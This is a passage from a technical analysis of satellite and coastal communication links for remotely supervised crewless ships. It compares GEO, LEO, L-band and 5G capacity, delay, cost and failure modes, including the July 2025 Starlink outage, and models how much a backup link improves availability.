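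Doubling the capacity of the 62.5 MHz channel through power alone would take five times the power, because the signal would have to be 15 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the channel's width would also double its capacity but would take only twice the power, because noise grows in proportion to bandwidth. This is why broadband satellites use frequencies above 10 GHz, where wide channels are available, even though rain weakens those signals more.

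The strength of the signal depends on the antennas, the transmitter and the distance:

S = P A₁ A₂ / (λ² d²)

Here P is the transmitter's power, A₁ and A₂ are the effective areas of the two antennas, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. A GEO satellite is 65 times as high as a LEO satellite at 550 km, so with the same transmitter, wavelength and antennas it would receive about 1/4,200 as much signal power. Larger antennas make up some of the difference. Doubling a dish's diameter quadruples its area, which would raise the capacity in the example above by 85%. *A Practical Comparison of GEO and LEO Satellite Communication Systems* (Hegarty, Omerdic and colleagues, 2023) describes the GEO antenna on the Irish research ship Tom Crean, a 1.03 m dish with a mechanism that keeps it pointed at the satellite as the ship rolls and pitches.

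All the ships in one beam share its capacity. The number of ships in a beam depends mainly on its width and where it points. Wei and colleagues estimate that nearly 80,000 ships are under way at any moment. If they were spread evenly over the ocean's 361 million square kilometres, there would be about one ship per 4,500 square kilometres. *LEO Satellite Based 5G Connectivity for Autonomous Vessels* (Yastrebova, 2019) gives beam widths on the order of 1,000 km for older satellites and 100 km for newer high-throughput satellites.

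Suppose a narrow beam and a wide beam can each carry 100 Mbps from ships to shore. The narrow beam covers 7,850 square kilometres and holds about two ships, which get 50 Mbps each. The wide beam covers a hundred times the area and holds about 174 ships. If they all transmit at once, each gets 0.57 Mbps, which is more than four times MUNIN's 128 kbps backup service but only a seventh of its 4 Mbps peak. The wide beam can still work if few ships need video at once. It could give 20 ships 4 Mbps each and the other 154 ships 128 kbps each, for a total of just under 100 Mbps.

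Ships cluster, so a narrow satellite beam over the Strait of Dover may cover far more than two ships, while one over the middle of the Atlantic may cover one or none.

### Broadband through GEO satellites

A GEO satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a few of them can cover most of the world's oceans. The drawback is the delay. The satellite is 35,786 km up, and a signal from ship to shore has to travel that distance twice:

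2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km per second ≈ 0.239 seconds

A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite takes at least 239 ms to travel one way between a ship and a ground station, and at least 477 ms for the round trip. These minimums apply when the ship and station are directly below the satellite. If both are at the edge of its view, each is about 41,700 km from it and the one-way delay rises to 278 ms.

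Actual round trips take longer because equipment and land networks add delays. *Measuring Low-Earth-Orbit Satellite Networks* (Zhao, 2025) gives 600 to 800 ms as typical. Hegarty and colleagues report that round trips on the Tom Crean's link averaged 591 ms over 82 minutes. If the ground station was near Oslo, where their test server stood, signal travel time accounts for about 520 ms of that.

Inmarsat designed its Global Xpress service to give a customer 50 Mbps down and 5 Mbps up, according to Wei and colleagues. Measured upload rates are lower. In speed tests from early 2025 cited by Ullah and colleagues, airliners using Viasat's GEO satellites had median rates of 50 Mbps down and about 1 Mbps up. The Tom Crean got 3.7 Mbps down and 1.7 Mbps up in December 2022, after its operators had arranged to raise the upload rate from the usual 756 kbps to 2,048 kbps.

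At 1 to 2 Mbps, a shore operator could have telemetry, radar, voice and one heavily compressed video stream, but not MUNIN's 4 Mbps service. However, the Tom Crean's 2,048 kbps was a committed information rate, which the provider had promised to deliver. Analysys Mason's *More wins for Starlink maritime* noted in 2023 that Starlink offered no such commitment. For a ship that must always be able to send a modest amount of data, a committed 2 Mbps could be more useful than 30 Mbps without a commitment.

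Some ships use satellites in medium Earth orbit. Wei and colleagues report that one such system, O3b, which Royal Caribbean cruise ships have used, provides up to 700 Mbps per ship with a delay of about 140 ms. O3b's standard service reaches only to 45 degrees of latitude, and a limited service extends to 62 degrees.

### L-band and other narrowband services

L-band services have much less spectrum, which by Shannon's formula keeps their data rates low. Inmarsat's fourth-generation satellites have a peak rate of 492 kbps, according to Wei and colleagues. Iridium's Certus 700 service, which uses 66 LEO satellites, delivers up to 704 kbps to the ship. Yastrebova gave 352 kbps as the top rate planned for an earlier version.

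These are maximum rates on a system that many users share. Wei and colleagues divided Inmarsat's 2016 throughput of 66 Gbps by the world's more than 2 million ships and got less than 33 kbps per ship. Many of those ships did not use Inmarsat, so the figure only roughly indicates how scarce capacity was.

Inmarsat's L-band signal has the same travel time as any other GEO signal. Iridium's satellites are much lower, at 781 km, but they pass data from one satellite to the next, which adds delay. Yastrebova cites reports of delays of up to half a second for voice and 20 seconds for data on the older Iridium system. An operator could approve a new route over a link with such long data delays, but could hardly steer the ship remotely.

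L-band data is also expensive. In 2023, 10 GB a month cost about $2,200 on Certus 700 and $2,950 on Inmarsat's FleetBroadband, according to Hegarty and colleagues. A continuous 128 kbps feed uses 41 GB a month, more than four times that allowance. The cost is a reason to keep the L-band link on standby or send only short reports over it.

### Broadband through LEO satellites

A signal takes 3.7 ms to travel up to a LEO satellite at 550 km and back down if the satellite is overhead. If the satellite is 25 degrees above the horizon for both the ship and the ground station, it is about 1,120 km from each and the trip takes 7.5 ms. The onward path usually adds more than this. Light travels 300 km per millisecond in space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre.

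*A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports the most recent measurements at sea. The researchers took a computer aboard the Utopia of the Seas near the Bahamas in December 2025 and the Silver Muse in the Adriatic in July 2026, and read data from the ships' Starlink terminals. The median round-trip time between a terminal and the place where Starlink joins the internet was 18 to 21 ms.

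One terminal typically carried 24 Mbps from the ship and 67 Mbps to it on the Utopia, and 16 and 28 Mbps on the Silver Muse. The terminals could carry more, because these rates reflect how much data passengers were using. In each ship's busiest minute, a single terminal sent 71 Mbps to shore from the Utopia and 52 Mbps from the Silver Muse. The higher figure is nearly 18 times MUNIN's peak. The researchers' laptop on the Silver Muse got only 4.5 Mbps to shore, apparently because the cruise line limits each passenger, but a crewless ship would have the whole terminal to itself.

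Both cruise ships sailed near land, where a satellite can usually see the ship and a ground station at the same time. In mid-ocean this is often impossible. The area that a satellite serves extends from the point below it by an angle θ, measured at the Earth's centre:

θ = 90° − ε − arcsin(R cos ε / (R + h))

Here R is the Earth's radius, h is the satellite's height and ε is the lowest elevation above the horizon at which an antenna can use the satellite. For a height of 550 km and a minimum elevation of 25 degrees, θ is 8.45 degrees, or about 940 km along the surface. The ship and the ground station can then be at most 1,880 km apart, and only while a satellite is midway between them. The middle of the crossing from Ireland to Newfoundland is about 1,500 km from either shore, so the link would work there only while a satellite was in a fairly small patch of sky. It would not work at all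 in the parts of the South Pacific that are more than 2,000 km from any land.

Laser links between satellites remove this limit. Data from the ship passes from one satellite to the next until it reaches one with a ground station in view. The slides *A multifaceted look at Starlink performance* give the example of a dish on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, that connects to the internet in Frankfurt, about 9,000 km away. However, Yastrebova lists the 720-satellite design of OneWeb, a Starlink competitor, as having no such links, so a ship using it would need a ground station within reach of the satellite overhead.

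Ullah and colleagues measured how delay increases with distance from a ground station, though from an airliner rather than a ship. On a flight from Honolulu to Japan in May 2025, they sent test messages to a Starlink ground station in Tokyo for five and a half hours. A straight line fitted to their 19,513 measurements rises from 19 ms at the point nearest Tokyo to 86 ms at 4,900 km. The delay grows by roughly 14 ms per 1,000 km, about twice the time light needs for the round trip. Travel time accounts for at most 39 of the 86 ms. The researchers suspect that the rest comes from queues on the satellites, congestion at ground stations and indirect routes.

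A ship on the same route would use the same satellites, so its delay should be similar. Even at 14 ms per 1,000 km, a path halfway round the world would take about 290 ms, less than half a typical GEO round trip.

The length of the onward path can also change while the ship is stationary. While the Silver Muse lay at berth in Bari, Starlink switched its connection point from Sofia to Milan, and it switched back after the ship had left. Zhao and colleagues concluded that neither distance nor national waters alone determines which connection point is used. A shore centre therefore has to measure its delay rather than calculate it from the ship's position.

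| Link | Reach | Ship to shore | Shore to ship | Round trip | Basis for rates and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | About 8–35 km from shore, depending on frequency | 41–49 Mbps | 50 Mbps (test target) | 38–41 ms; over 450 ms for the slowest 1% | Denizer and colleagues |
| AIS | About 46 km from shore | 9.6 kbps per channel, shared | Same channels | Depends on wait for a slot | Alqurashi and colleagues |
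| GEO broadband | Most oceans, to about 76° latitude | 1–2 Mbps | 4–50 Mbps | 590–760 ms | Hegarty and colleagues; Ullah and colleagues |
| L-band | As GEO (Inmarsat); worldwide (Iridium) | Under 0.5 Mbps | Up to 0.7 Mbps | Over half a second (Inmarsat) | Wei and colleagues; Hegarty and colleagues |
| LEO broadband | Nearly worldwide | 36 Mbps on average in Kiel; up to 71 Mbps on a cruise ship | Up to 162 Mbps on a cruise ship | About 20 ms near land; 86 ms at 4,900 km | Denizer and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; Ullah and colleagues |

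### Controlling an underwater vehicle over GEO and LEO links

Hegarty and colleagues tested whether the difference in delay matters to someone operating a machine at sea. On 16 December 2022, the Tom Crean was off the coast of Cork with a remotely operated underwater vehicle from the University of Limerick, which was holding position at 29 m. An operator in County Sligo took control of the vehicle through ordinary remote-desktop software, first over the ship's GEO link and then over a standard Starlink dish on the roof of the control cabin.

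Each time, the operator turned the vehicle in steps of one degree, up to five degrees, and then changed its depth in steps of 10 cm. Whenever she clicked the mouse, she said "click" over a separate voice connection so that the pilot on board could compare when she gave the command with when the vehicle responded.

In a speed test, the round trip took 627 ms over GEO and 91 ms over LEO (Starlink). The ship-to-shore rate was 1.68 Mbps over GEO and 12.96 Mbps over LEO, and the shore-to-ship rate was 3.70 Mbps over GEO and 50.98 Mbps over LEO. The Starlink delay would probably have been shorter if the team had not had to use a mobile phone as a relay between the Starlink router and the control computer.

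Even so, the operator completed the exercise over both links. The pilot on board noticed no lag, and the operator saw only a slight delay on her display. Turning the vehicle used about 0.12 Mbps from ship to shore on either link. When she opened a screen of moving graphs, peak use rose to 1.56 Mbps over GEO and 1.89 Mbps over LEO. The GEO peak was 93% of that link's speed-test rate, which left almost no capacity for a camera picture.

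The GEO link was good enough because the operator only set a new heading or depth, and software on the ship controlled the thrusters to hold the vehicle there. The equivalent on a cargo ship is sending a new heading to the autopilot, which is a form of supervisory intervention. The trial shows much less about direct steering, because the operator had no live video, the movements were tiny, the vehicle had nothing to avoid, and the team ran only one speed test per link, close to shore. The researchers claimed only that both links could support "high-level" control, and planned to add video later.

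### High latitudes

From a ship in the Arctic, a GEO satellite is low in the southern sky or below the horizon. For a satellite at a height of 35,786 km and an elevation of zero, the formula for θ gives 81.3 degrees, so the satellite is below the horizon north of about 81°N. If the antenna needs an elevation of at least 5 degrees, the limit is 76.3°N. These limits match those Yastrebova reports for Inmarsat, whose coverage was intended to reach 81°N but in practice reaches about 76°N.

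Those limits apply only on the satellite's own line of longitude. For a ship 40 degrees east or west of it, the 5-degree limit falls to 72°N. More GEO satellites can fill the gaps in longitude, but they cannot push the limit beyond 76 degrees because they all have to stay above the equator.

LEO satellites can fly over the poles, but many do not. An orbit's tilt to the equator sets the highest latitude the satellite reaches. Globalstar's satellites, whose orbits tilt by 52 degrees, cover none of the Arctic. Hegarty and colleagues list Starlink orbits with tilts of 53, 70 and 97.5 degrees, and only the satellites at 97.5 degrees pass near the poles. In 2025, Ullah and colleagues still described Starlink as sparse in the Arctic. OneWeb's orbits tilt by nearly 88 degrees, and its first commercial installation on a ship was on the German research vessel Polarstern in 2023.

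In a master's thesis at Tampere University in Finland, Yastrebova examined what satellite constellation an autonomous ship in the Arctic would need. In one scenario, the ship sends a drone ahead to look for ice, and an operator ashore can take over when the drone finds an iceberg. During remote control, at least one satellite must always be available, and no more than one bit in a million may be wrong. The ship sends 16.6 Mbps to shore. Short interruptions are acceptable in a second scenario, where the ship surveys ice and oil spills on its own.

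One researcher simulated ten ships on the main Arctic routes for 24 hours. Full coverage required at least 45 satellites in polar orbits at 1,000 km, 78 at 600 km or 98 at 500 km. Lower orbits need more satellites because each one covers less of the Earth. She preferred larger designs, with 60, 112 and 135 satellites at the same heights, because they leave more satellites in reserve. At 1,000 km, a ship could reach an average of five satellites at a time with the larger design and three with the smaller. Coverage also depends on how the orbits are arranged. When she simulated the constellation that the Canadian company Telesat was then planning, its polar orbits left gaps where they were farthest apart.

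The requirement of 16.6 Mbps is probably too high. It includes 10 Mbps for augmented reality, which draws obstacles and a suggested route over the camera picture, but software ashore could draw the same overlay from a target list sent at a few kilobits per second. Augmented reality also sets the study's strictest delay limit, 20 ms, which the study's own examples exceed with one-way delays of 21 and 24 ms. Without augmented reality, the ship would need 6.6 Mbps, and the delay limit for remote control would be 100 ms.

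The simulation tested coverage and signal quality, but not whether many ships could share the satellites. Thousands of LEO satellites are now in orbit, so the number needed for Arctic coverage is no longer daunting, but those satellites have to be in the right orbits.

### Whether capacity falls with distance

*Performance Analysis of End-to-End LEO Satellite-Aided Shore-to-Ship Communications* (2025) models a ship's switch from a coast station to a satellite. In the model, the ship uses the coast signal while it is strong enough, and beyond a threshold distance the satellite link determines the ship's capacity.

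The change in capacity at that point depends on the ship's equipment. A ship that switches from 5G to GEO broadband might drop from more than 40 Mbps to 1 or 2 Mbps within an hour of leaving port, and stay there until it nears the opposite coast. Based on the Kiel figures, a ship that switches to LEO broadband would drop only to about 36 Mbps. If it stays on a fading 5G signal too long, its capacity may even rise when it switches.

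After that, the ship's share of a LEO satellite's capacity could grow as the ship moves away from land. Zhao and colleagues explain that a ship on a standard maritime subscription may have to share the capacity of its cell, the patch of sea that a beam serves, with other users, and that this is most likely in harbours and close to shore. In mid-ocean, a ship may be the only user in a wide area. A shipping company can also buy a Starlink service that combines six or more terminals and reserves part of a beam for them. It provides up to 600 Mbps from ship to shore, far more than any remote operator needs.

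A ship probably gets as much upload capacity in mid-ocean as near land, but no one has shown this yet. The ferry was in a fjord, the cruise ships were near the Bahamas and in the Adriatic, and Ullah and colleagues measured delay but not data rates on the Pacific flight. Even a ship that is the only user in its cell may have a slow connection, because its data shares laser links and a distant ground station with other users' data.

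Legal restrictions cause some of the gaps in LEO coverage near land. Marpoint, which sells connectivity to ships, lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries where restrictions prevent the use of Starlink within 12 nautical miles of shore. A ship that crossed the Pacific on Starlink would have to switch to another link just as it entered the crowded approaches to Shanghai.

### Service plans, data caps and prices

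Starlink's prices also change at the 12-mile line for some users. The Mobile Internet Resource Center, which reviews mobile internet services, reports that a new plan for small private boats includes unlimited data in territorial waters, while the price of data on the open ocean triples from $2 to $6 per gigabyte. Skippers on this plan pay extra for data where the fewest people are competing for it. The increase takes effect on 27 September 2026, according to a Starlink notice quoted in Panbo's *Starlink addresses roaming for global cruisers, but introduces a size problem*.

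Cargo ships use plans such as Starlink's Global Priority, which covers coastal waters and the open ocean at the same price but limits the amount of data. *RS Starlink Global Priority Airtime Rate Sheet Pricing*, from the reseller KVH, lists 50 GB a month for $250 and $2 for each further gigabyte. In 2025, KVH gave Starlink's own prices as $650 for 500 GB and $1,150 for 1 terabyte (TB, 1,000 GB).

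At those rates, supervising a crewless ship is cheap. A continuous 128 kbps feed uses 41 GB a month, which fits within the smallest plan. A ship that also sends 4 Mbps for one hour a day uses 94 GB, which costs about $338. Continuous transmission at 4 Mbps would use about 1.3 TB a month and exceed the 1 TB plan. In 2015, Maritime Reporter expected a dedicated 4 Mbps link to cost at least $60,000 a month, but that price would have included reserved capacity, which the standard Starlink plan does not include.

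Prices have risen since. The South Korean reseller KT SAT planned to raise the price of an extra 50 GB from 190,000 to 291,000 won on 1 November 2026, an increase of 53% (서, 2026, *스타링크, 국내 상륙 1년도 안 돼 해상요금 53% 인상*). It did so because SpaceX, which owns Starlink, had announced a price increase to resellers worldwide. If the whole $338 bill rose by the same proportion, it would come to about $520.

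Running out of data is a larger concern for a crewless ship. KVH sells extra data by the gigabyte, but only to customers who have opted in. Starlink can also slow a connection to 1 Mbps, but according to the Mobile Internet Resource Center, its terms do not clearly state whether this slower service is available in the open ocean. At 1 Mbps, an operator could still receive radar, telemetry and still pictures, but not MUNIN's 3 Mbps video. Streaming video at 4 Mbps around the clock for a week during an engine problem would use about 300 GB, six times the smallest monthly allowance. The shore centre should therefore arrange for extra data before the voyage and monitor the ship's usage closely.

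## How links fail at sea and what a backup adds

A ship can lose its link to shore even with a good terminal and plenty of data left on its plan. Most gaps are very short, usually about a second or less on the two cruise ships where Zhao and colleagues measured Starlink. But in July 2025 the whole Starlink network went down for two and a half hours. A backup link hardly helps with one-second gaps, because switching to it usually takes longer than that. It can help a great deal in a long outage, unless the same cause has disabled the backup too.

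### Rain

Rain weakens radio signals, especially at high frequencies. According to *Reading the Sky to Forecast the Ground* (2026), rain that weakens a signal by a few tenths of a decibel (dB) in Ku-band, which Starlink's terminals use, weakens it by several decibels in the higher Ka-band, which links the satellites to ground stations. A loss of 0.3 dB removes 7% of the signal's power, and a loss of 5 dB removes two-thirds. A ship under a clear sky can therefore lose capacity because of rain over a distant ground station. During one storm in the study, data rates roughly halved in both directions and outages became more common.

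Ullah, Heikkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Weather on Satellite Communication*, tested a Starlink terminal on a parked vehicle in Oulu, Finland. In rain of up to 12.5 mm an hour, the median upload rate fell from 20.9 to 10.5 Mbps, which is still more than twice MUNIN's 4 Mbps peak. The upload also dropped out six times within two minutes, for a second each time. The link carried at least some data more than 98.5% of the time in rain, but it could have reached 4 Mbps less often. Tropical downpours can be several times heavier than the rain in Oulu.

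GEO broadband in Ka-band is more vulnerable to rain, because the ship's own signal then uses the rain-sensitive frequencies. Höyhtyä and Martio note that L-band works even in heavy rain. Inmarsat therefore combined the two for a Rolls-Royce project on autonomous ships, using L-band when rain or a lack of coverage stopped the Ka-band service (Seatrade Maritime's *Inmarsat spawns new GX hybrid service for Rolls-Royce autonomous ships*).

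### Blockage and heavy seas

A ship's funnel, mast, cranes or stacked containers can block part of the sky, and so can structures in port. The Silver Muse recorded 364 outages in 131.7 hours, nearly three an hour. The Utopia of the Seas recorded 44 in 83.5 hours, about one every two hours. Blockage caused 84 of the Silver Muse's outages and none of the Utopia's. Most of the 84 happened while the ship lay next to a bridge in Dubrovnik. During one outage there, the terminal failed to connect to several other satellites, and the link returned only at the network's next scheduled change of satellite, eight seconds after the signal dropped.

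If every outage had lasted one second, availability would have been 99.92% on the Silver Muse and 99.99% on the Utopia. Some outages lasted several seconds, so actual availability was probably a little lower.

A ship's funnel always blocks the same part of its satellite terminal's view. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stationary terminal among trees spent far less time blocked when it switched satellites before an obstacle got in the way. Switching early might also work around a ship's funnel, but the researchers tested it only on land.

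They also drove a terminal about 500 km on American roads. Searching the sky for a satellite took up as much as 45% of the total outage time, because the moving terminal kept losing its line of sight. At sea, rolling can have a similar effect. The flat terminal that Starlink recommends for use in motion and in extreme weather has a 140-degree field of view, so when level it can use satellites down to 20 degrees above the horizon. A 20-degree roll raises that limit to 40 degrees on one side, so a satellite at 30 degrees on that side would drop out of view with every such roll.

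A Starlink terminal usually has another satellite in view, but a GEO dish has to stay pointed at the same one and loses it if the ship moves faster or farther than the dish's mount can follow. Wei and colleagues warn that waves may cause frequent interruptions by changing the height and angle of ships' antennas, although they were writing about radio to shore and between ships. The cruise-ship figures come from the Bahamas and the Adriatic, so they are a poor guide to a cargo ship in a North Atlantic gale, when rain is also likely and the operator may need the link more than usual.

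### Handovers and congestion

Starlink reassigns each terminal to a satellite every 15 seconds. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) explains how such a handover can fail. The terminal may not receive or decode the command, its timing may not be synchronized with the satellite or the ground station, or it may fail to retune to the new beam. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) attributes most Starlink outages to handovers and finds that most outages last less than two seconds.

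Handovers rarely fail. The Utopia went through about 20,000 handovers during the measurements, so even if all 44 outages came from handovers, only one in 455 failed. On the Silver Muse, at most one in 113 handovers failed, not counting blockages. A GEO link avoids the problem almost entirely, because the ship changes satellite or beam only a few times on an ocean crossing.

Changes on the ground can also interrupt an operator's session. Starlink moved the Silver Muse to another connection point five times in five and a half days, and each time the terminal got a new internet address. Software that relies on the old address loses its connection and has to reconnect, even though the satellite link still works.

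Congestion usually slows a link instead of cutting it, but *Robust Live Streaming* found that outages became much more frequent in the late afternoon and peaked at 20:00, when most people are online. It suggests that handovers fail more often when each satellite has to make more of them. A ship in mid-ocean has few neighbours competing for capacity, but a fleet can cause its own congestion. *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes US Navy tests in April 2025 in which Starlink struggled to serve several unmanned boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report also faulted equipment from two other suppliers.

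### Power cuts, broken equipment and faults ashore

A blackout on board cuts every link that has no battery. The flat Starlink terminal draws 110 to 150 watts on average, so running it for a day takes at most 3.6 kilowatt-hours, which is not much for a ship. The router and the computers that feed it need battery power too. Zhao and colleagues left terminal restarts out of their breakdown of outages because restarts are unrelated to the satellite link. Availability figures based on such data are therefore of little use for assessing power failures.

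Broken equipment is a bigger problem without a crew, because nobody can replace a terminal until the ship reaches port. Suppose a ship makes one 14-day passage after another, and its terminal breaks on average once in five years. After each failure, the ship sails without it for an average of seven days. That comes to 34 hours of outage a year, far more than all the one-second gaps combined. A spare terminal prevents most of this outage. If the two break independently, both will fail on the same passage only about once in 650 years.

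Faults on land can cut off a ship whose own equipment is working. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, warns that power cuts, software faults and natural disasters at ground stations or data centres could interrupt service, and that one failure can set off others. It does not estimate how often this happens. If a ground station fails, Starlink can use its laser links to reach another, but a network without such links may have no other station in range. Operators can also lose contact with all their ships at once if a digger cuts the only internet cable to the shore centre.

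### Solar storms, jamming and cyberattack

APNIC's *Investigating Starlink's performance during the May 2024 solar superstorm* (2025) reports packet loss and longer round trips on Starlink's satellite links during the storm. The researchers could not find the root cause because Starlink reveals little about its network. Most of their data came from North America and Europe. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere affect low frequencies most, so a solar storm may disrupt an L-band backup more than the main link.

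Jamming adds unwanted signals to the noise in Shannon's formula. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, and jamming then triples the noise, log₂(1 + S/N) falls from 2 to 1 and the capacity halves. On board, jamming can look much like rain fade. It lasts until the ship leaves the affected area or the interference stops, which could take hours near a conflict zone. A ship can defend itself with antennas that pick up little from any direction but the satellite's, a backup in another frequency band, and a route that avoids known trouble spots. Interference may also disrupt satellite positioning, so the ship needs another way to work out where it is.

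A cyberattack could cut the link, or leave it working and feed the operator false data. False data may be more dangerous, because the operator has no obvious reason to suspect a problem. The ship and the shore centre should encrypt their messages, verify who sent them and reject any that fail the check. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that a cyberattack could also disable a significant number of its satellites, but gives no probability.

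### The Starlink outage of 24 July 2025

The best-documented long outage was Starlink's on 24 July 2025. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that terminals in every region lost service at once, at about 19:13 UTC. Some could not find a satellite. Others reached a ground station, but their data got no further. A few connected briefly, lost many packets and then failed again. Service began to return at about 21:31, and most places had it back by 21:40.

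Starlink had more than 6 million users in about 140 countries at the time, and the outage tracker Downdetector received as many as 61,000 reports, according to a Reuters story in Daily Maverick (2025). Doug Madory of the internet analysis firm Kentik told Reuters that the outage was probably Starlink's longest (RNZ (2025)).

Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice president of engineering, said the outage lasted about 2.5 hours and blamed a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025)). ThousandEyes had reached a similar conclusion from the pattern of failures. Service failed everywhere at once and stayed down for longer than the 91 to 95 minutes a Starlink satellite takes to circle the Earth, whereas broken satellites would have caused gaps that moved from region to region and returned with each orbit. This pointed to the control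 plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and chooses routes for their data. SpaceX reportedly told resellers that the cause was a software upgrade to the ground computers that run the control plane.

SpaceX did not say how many subscribers lost service, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025), and there seems to be no public count of affected ships. Because the fault was global, a ship in mid-ocean that relied on Starlink would presumably have lost its link. At 15 knots, it would have travelled about 69 km in 2.5 hours with nobody ashore able to see it.

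Another global Starlink outage, in August 2025, provides better evidence of the effect on uncrewed vessels. Jeans reports from internal Navy documents that it left two dozen unmanned US Navy vessels drifting off California and halted their tests for almost an hour. Navy officials realised that Starlink was a single point of failure for the whole group.

A GEO or L-band service from another company, with its own satellites and control software, should have kept working during the July outage. A second Starlink terminal or a Starlink subscription from a different reseller would not have helped, because both use the same network. So does Starlink's cheap Standby plan, which provides 500 kbps for emergencies and backup. ThousandEyes advises customers to combine Starlink with a connection that does not depend on Starlink's control plane.

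With MUNIN's 128 kbps backup, a ship could have sent up to 144 MB during the outage. Through the reduced feed described earlier, the operator would have received 225 radar pictures, 15 camera stills and a continuous list of targets, enough to follow the ship and approve a change of route.

However, many ships would have switched to their backups at once. The shipping company Oldendorff is adding Starlink to more than 80 ships that already have GEO broadband and a mobile-satellite backup, according to MarineLink's *Marlink Expands Partnership with Oldendorff through Starlink Deployment* (2026). If 80 ships each needed 128 kbps from an L-band network, together they would need about 10 Mbps, and other companies' ships would need capacity too. A backup that works well when one ship tests it might be much slower when many ships need it at the same time. A committed data rate would reduce that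 risk.

### What an availability figure allows

If a provider promises 99.5% availability over a year, the link can be down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours, an average of 1.7 hours per 14-day passage. The provider could have 17 outages as long as the one in July 2025 and still meet its annual guarantee. But a single outage of that length during a 14-day passage would reduce a ship's availability for that voyage to 99.26%.

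Long network-wide outages seem to be uncommon. There were at least two in 2025, in July and August. Outage.Report's *Is Starlink down?*, which relies on users' reports, lists only one incident, lasting 17 minutes, in the twelve months to November 2026. If there are one or two long outages a year, a ship has roughly a 4 to 7% chance of experiencing one on a 14-day passage.

How much worse one long outage is than many short ones depends on how long the ship can wait for a decision from shore. Suppose it can safely wait T minutes, the link is down for a share u of the time, and each outage lasts g minutes. The wait is too long only if the ship needs the operator during the first g − T minutes of an outage. For outages longer than T, the share of time in which this can happen is

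u (1 − T/g)

If a ship can wait five minutes for a link that is available 99.5% of the time, one-minute outages never make it wait too long. With ten-minute outages, the wait is too long 0.25% of the time. If all 101 minutes of downtime on a 14-day passage come in a single outage, that rises to 0.48%, close to the total downtime of 0.5%.

Short gaps are worse than one long outage for an operator who is steering. If the same 101 minutes of outage are split into one-second gaps, the operator is interrupted about 18 times an hour, or about six times in a 20-minute session. With a single long outage, a session at a random time has only a 0.6% chance of being affected, although the operator then loses control for much longer. A service contract should therefore limit the longest outage as well as the total outage time.

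### Two links on one ship

If two links each have 99.5% availability and fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005). This is about 13 minutes a year, or about 30 seconds on a 14-day passage.

Links on the same ship are rarely independent. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both. If β is the share of each link's downtime that comes from such events, both links are down for a share of time equal to

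βu + ((1 − β)u)²

With u at 0.5% and β at 10%, common causes take down both links 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year. Independent failures that overlap add 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, 21 times what it would be if all failures were independent. With β at 1%, the total is 39 minutes, still three times the figure for independent links.

Removing shared causes of failure therefore reduces outage time far more than making each link slightly better. Halving β, the share of failures with a shared cause, to 5% cuts outages by 2.2 hours a year, while halving only the independent failures of both links cuts them by eight minutes. Adding a third link cuts them by at most 11 minutes if the same shared causes disable it too.

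The assumed 10% may be too low for two terminals on the same network. *Network Characteristics of LEO Satellite Constellations* (2022) describes a test in which two nearby Starlink dishes streamed video at the same time. Three of the 19 interruptions on one dish (16%) coincided with interruptions on the other, and these made up about 38% of the second dish's total. The paper attributes the overlap to the satellite path that the dishes shared. The test was small and on land, but if β were between 16 and 38%, two 99.5% links would be down together for roughly 7 to 17 hours a year.

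Satellite links from different companies can still fail together. If both antennas are on the same mast, one lightning strike or falling crane wire can destroy them, and the funnel may block both on the same heading. Both links may draw power from the same switchboard. They may also share a router, so that a faulty software update to it stops all communication. On shore, data from both companies may pass through the same data centre or reach the operators over the same cable. Heavy rain can weaken Ku-band and Ka-band links together, and a solar storm can affect every satellite service at once.

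A ship can carry many terminals that all depend on the same equipment and network. On the Utopia, Zhao and colleagues' computer reached 11 Starlink terminals through one onboard router, and all of them connected to the internet at Miami. This setup handles a blocked or broken terminal well, but not a failure of the router or of Starlink.

| Failure | Typical duration | Measured frequency | Would a second Starlink terminal help? | Would an L-band backup help? |
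|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Seconds to minutes | Six one-second gaps in two minutes of moderate rain | No | Yes |
| Blockage | Seconds | 84 in 131.7 hours, mostly in port | Yes, in another position | Yes, in another position |
| Heavy seas | Probably seconds | No figures from ships | Partly | Partly |
| Failed handover | Under 2 seconds | At most 1 in 113 on one ship and 1 in 455 on another | Often | Only if both links run at once |
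| Congestion | Hours at busy times | Outages peak at 20:00 on land | No | Yes, unless it is congested too |
| Onboard power cut | Until power returns | No figures | Only with separate power | Only with separate power |
| Broken terminal | Until the next port | No figures | Yes | Yes |
| Ground-network fault | Seconds to hours | No figures | Rarely | Yes, with a separate route ashore |
| Network-wide outage | About 1 to 2.5 hours | At least two in 2025 | No | Yes |
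| Jamming | Until the ship leaves the area or it stops | No figures | No | Possibly |
| Cyberattack | Hours or longer | No figures | Rarely | Yes, with separate equipment and passwords |

### When the backup is much slower

The calculation above counts the ship as connected if either link works, but an operator can do less over the backup. If the main link carries 4 Mbps and the backup carries 128 kbps, either is enough for monitoring. With β at 10%, monitoring stops for about 4.6 hours a year. Steering by live video needs the main link, so it is unavailable for all 43.8 hours a year that the main link is down.

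If Starlink fails while an operator is steering a ship around fishing boats, the video freezes. The backup then restores contact with the ship, but the operator gets only occasional radar pictures and stills instead of live video. The display should clearly show the age of each picture, because a frozen view of calm water looks much like a live one.

The ship also has to discard its unsent video when it changes links, because each second of 3 Mbps video could delay an alarm by 23 seconds at 128 kbps.

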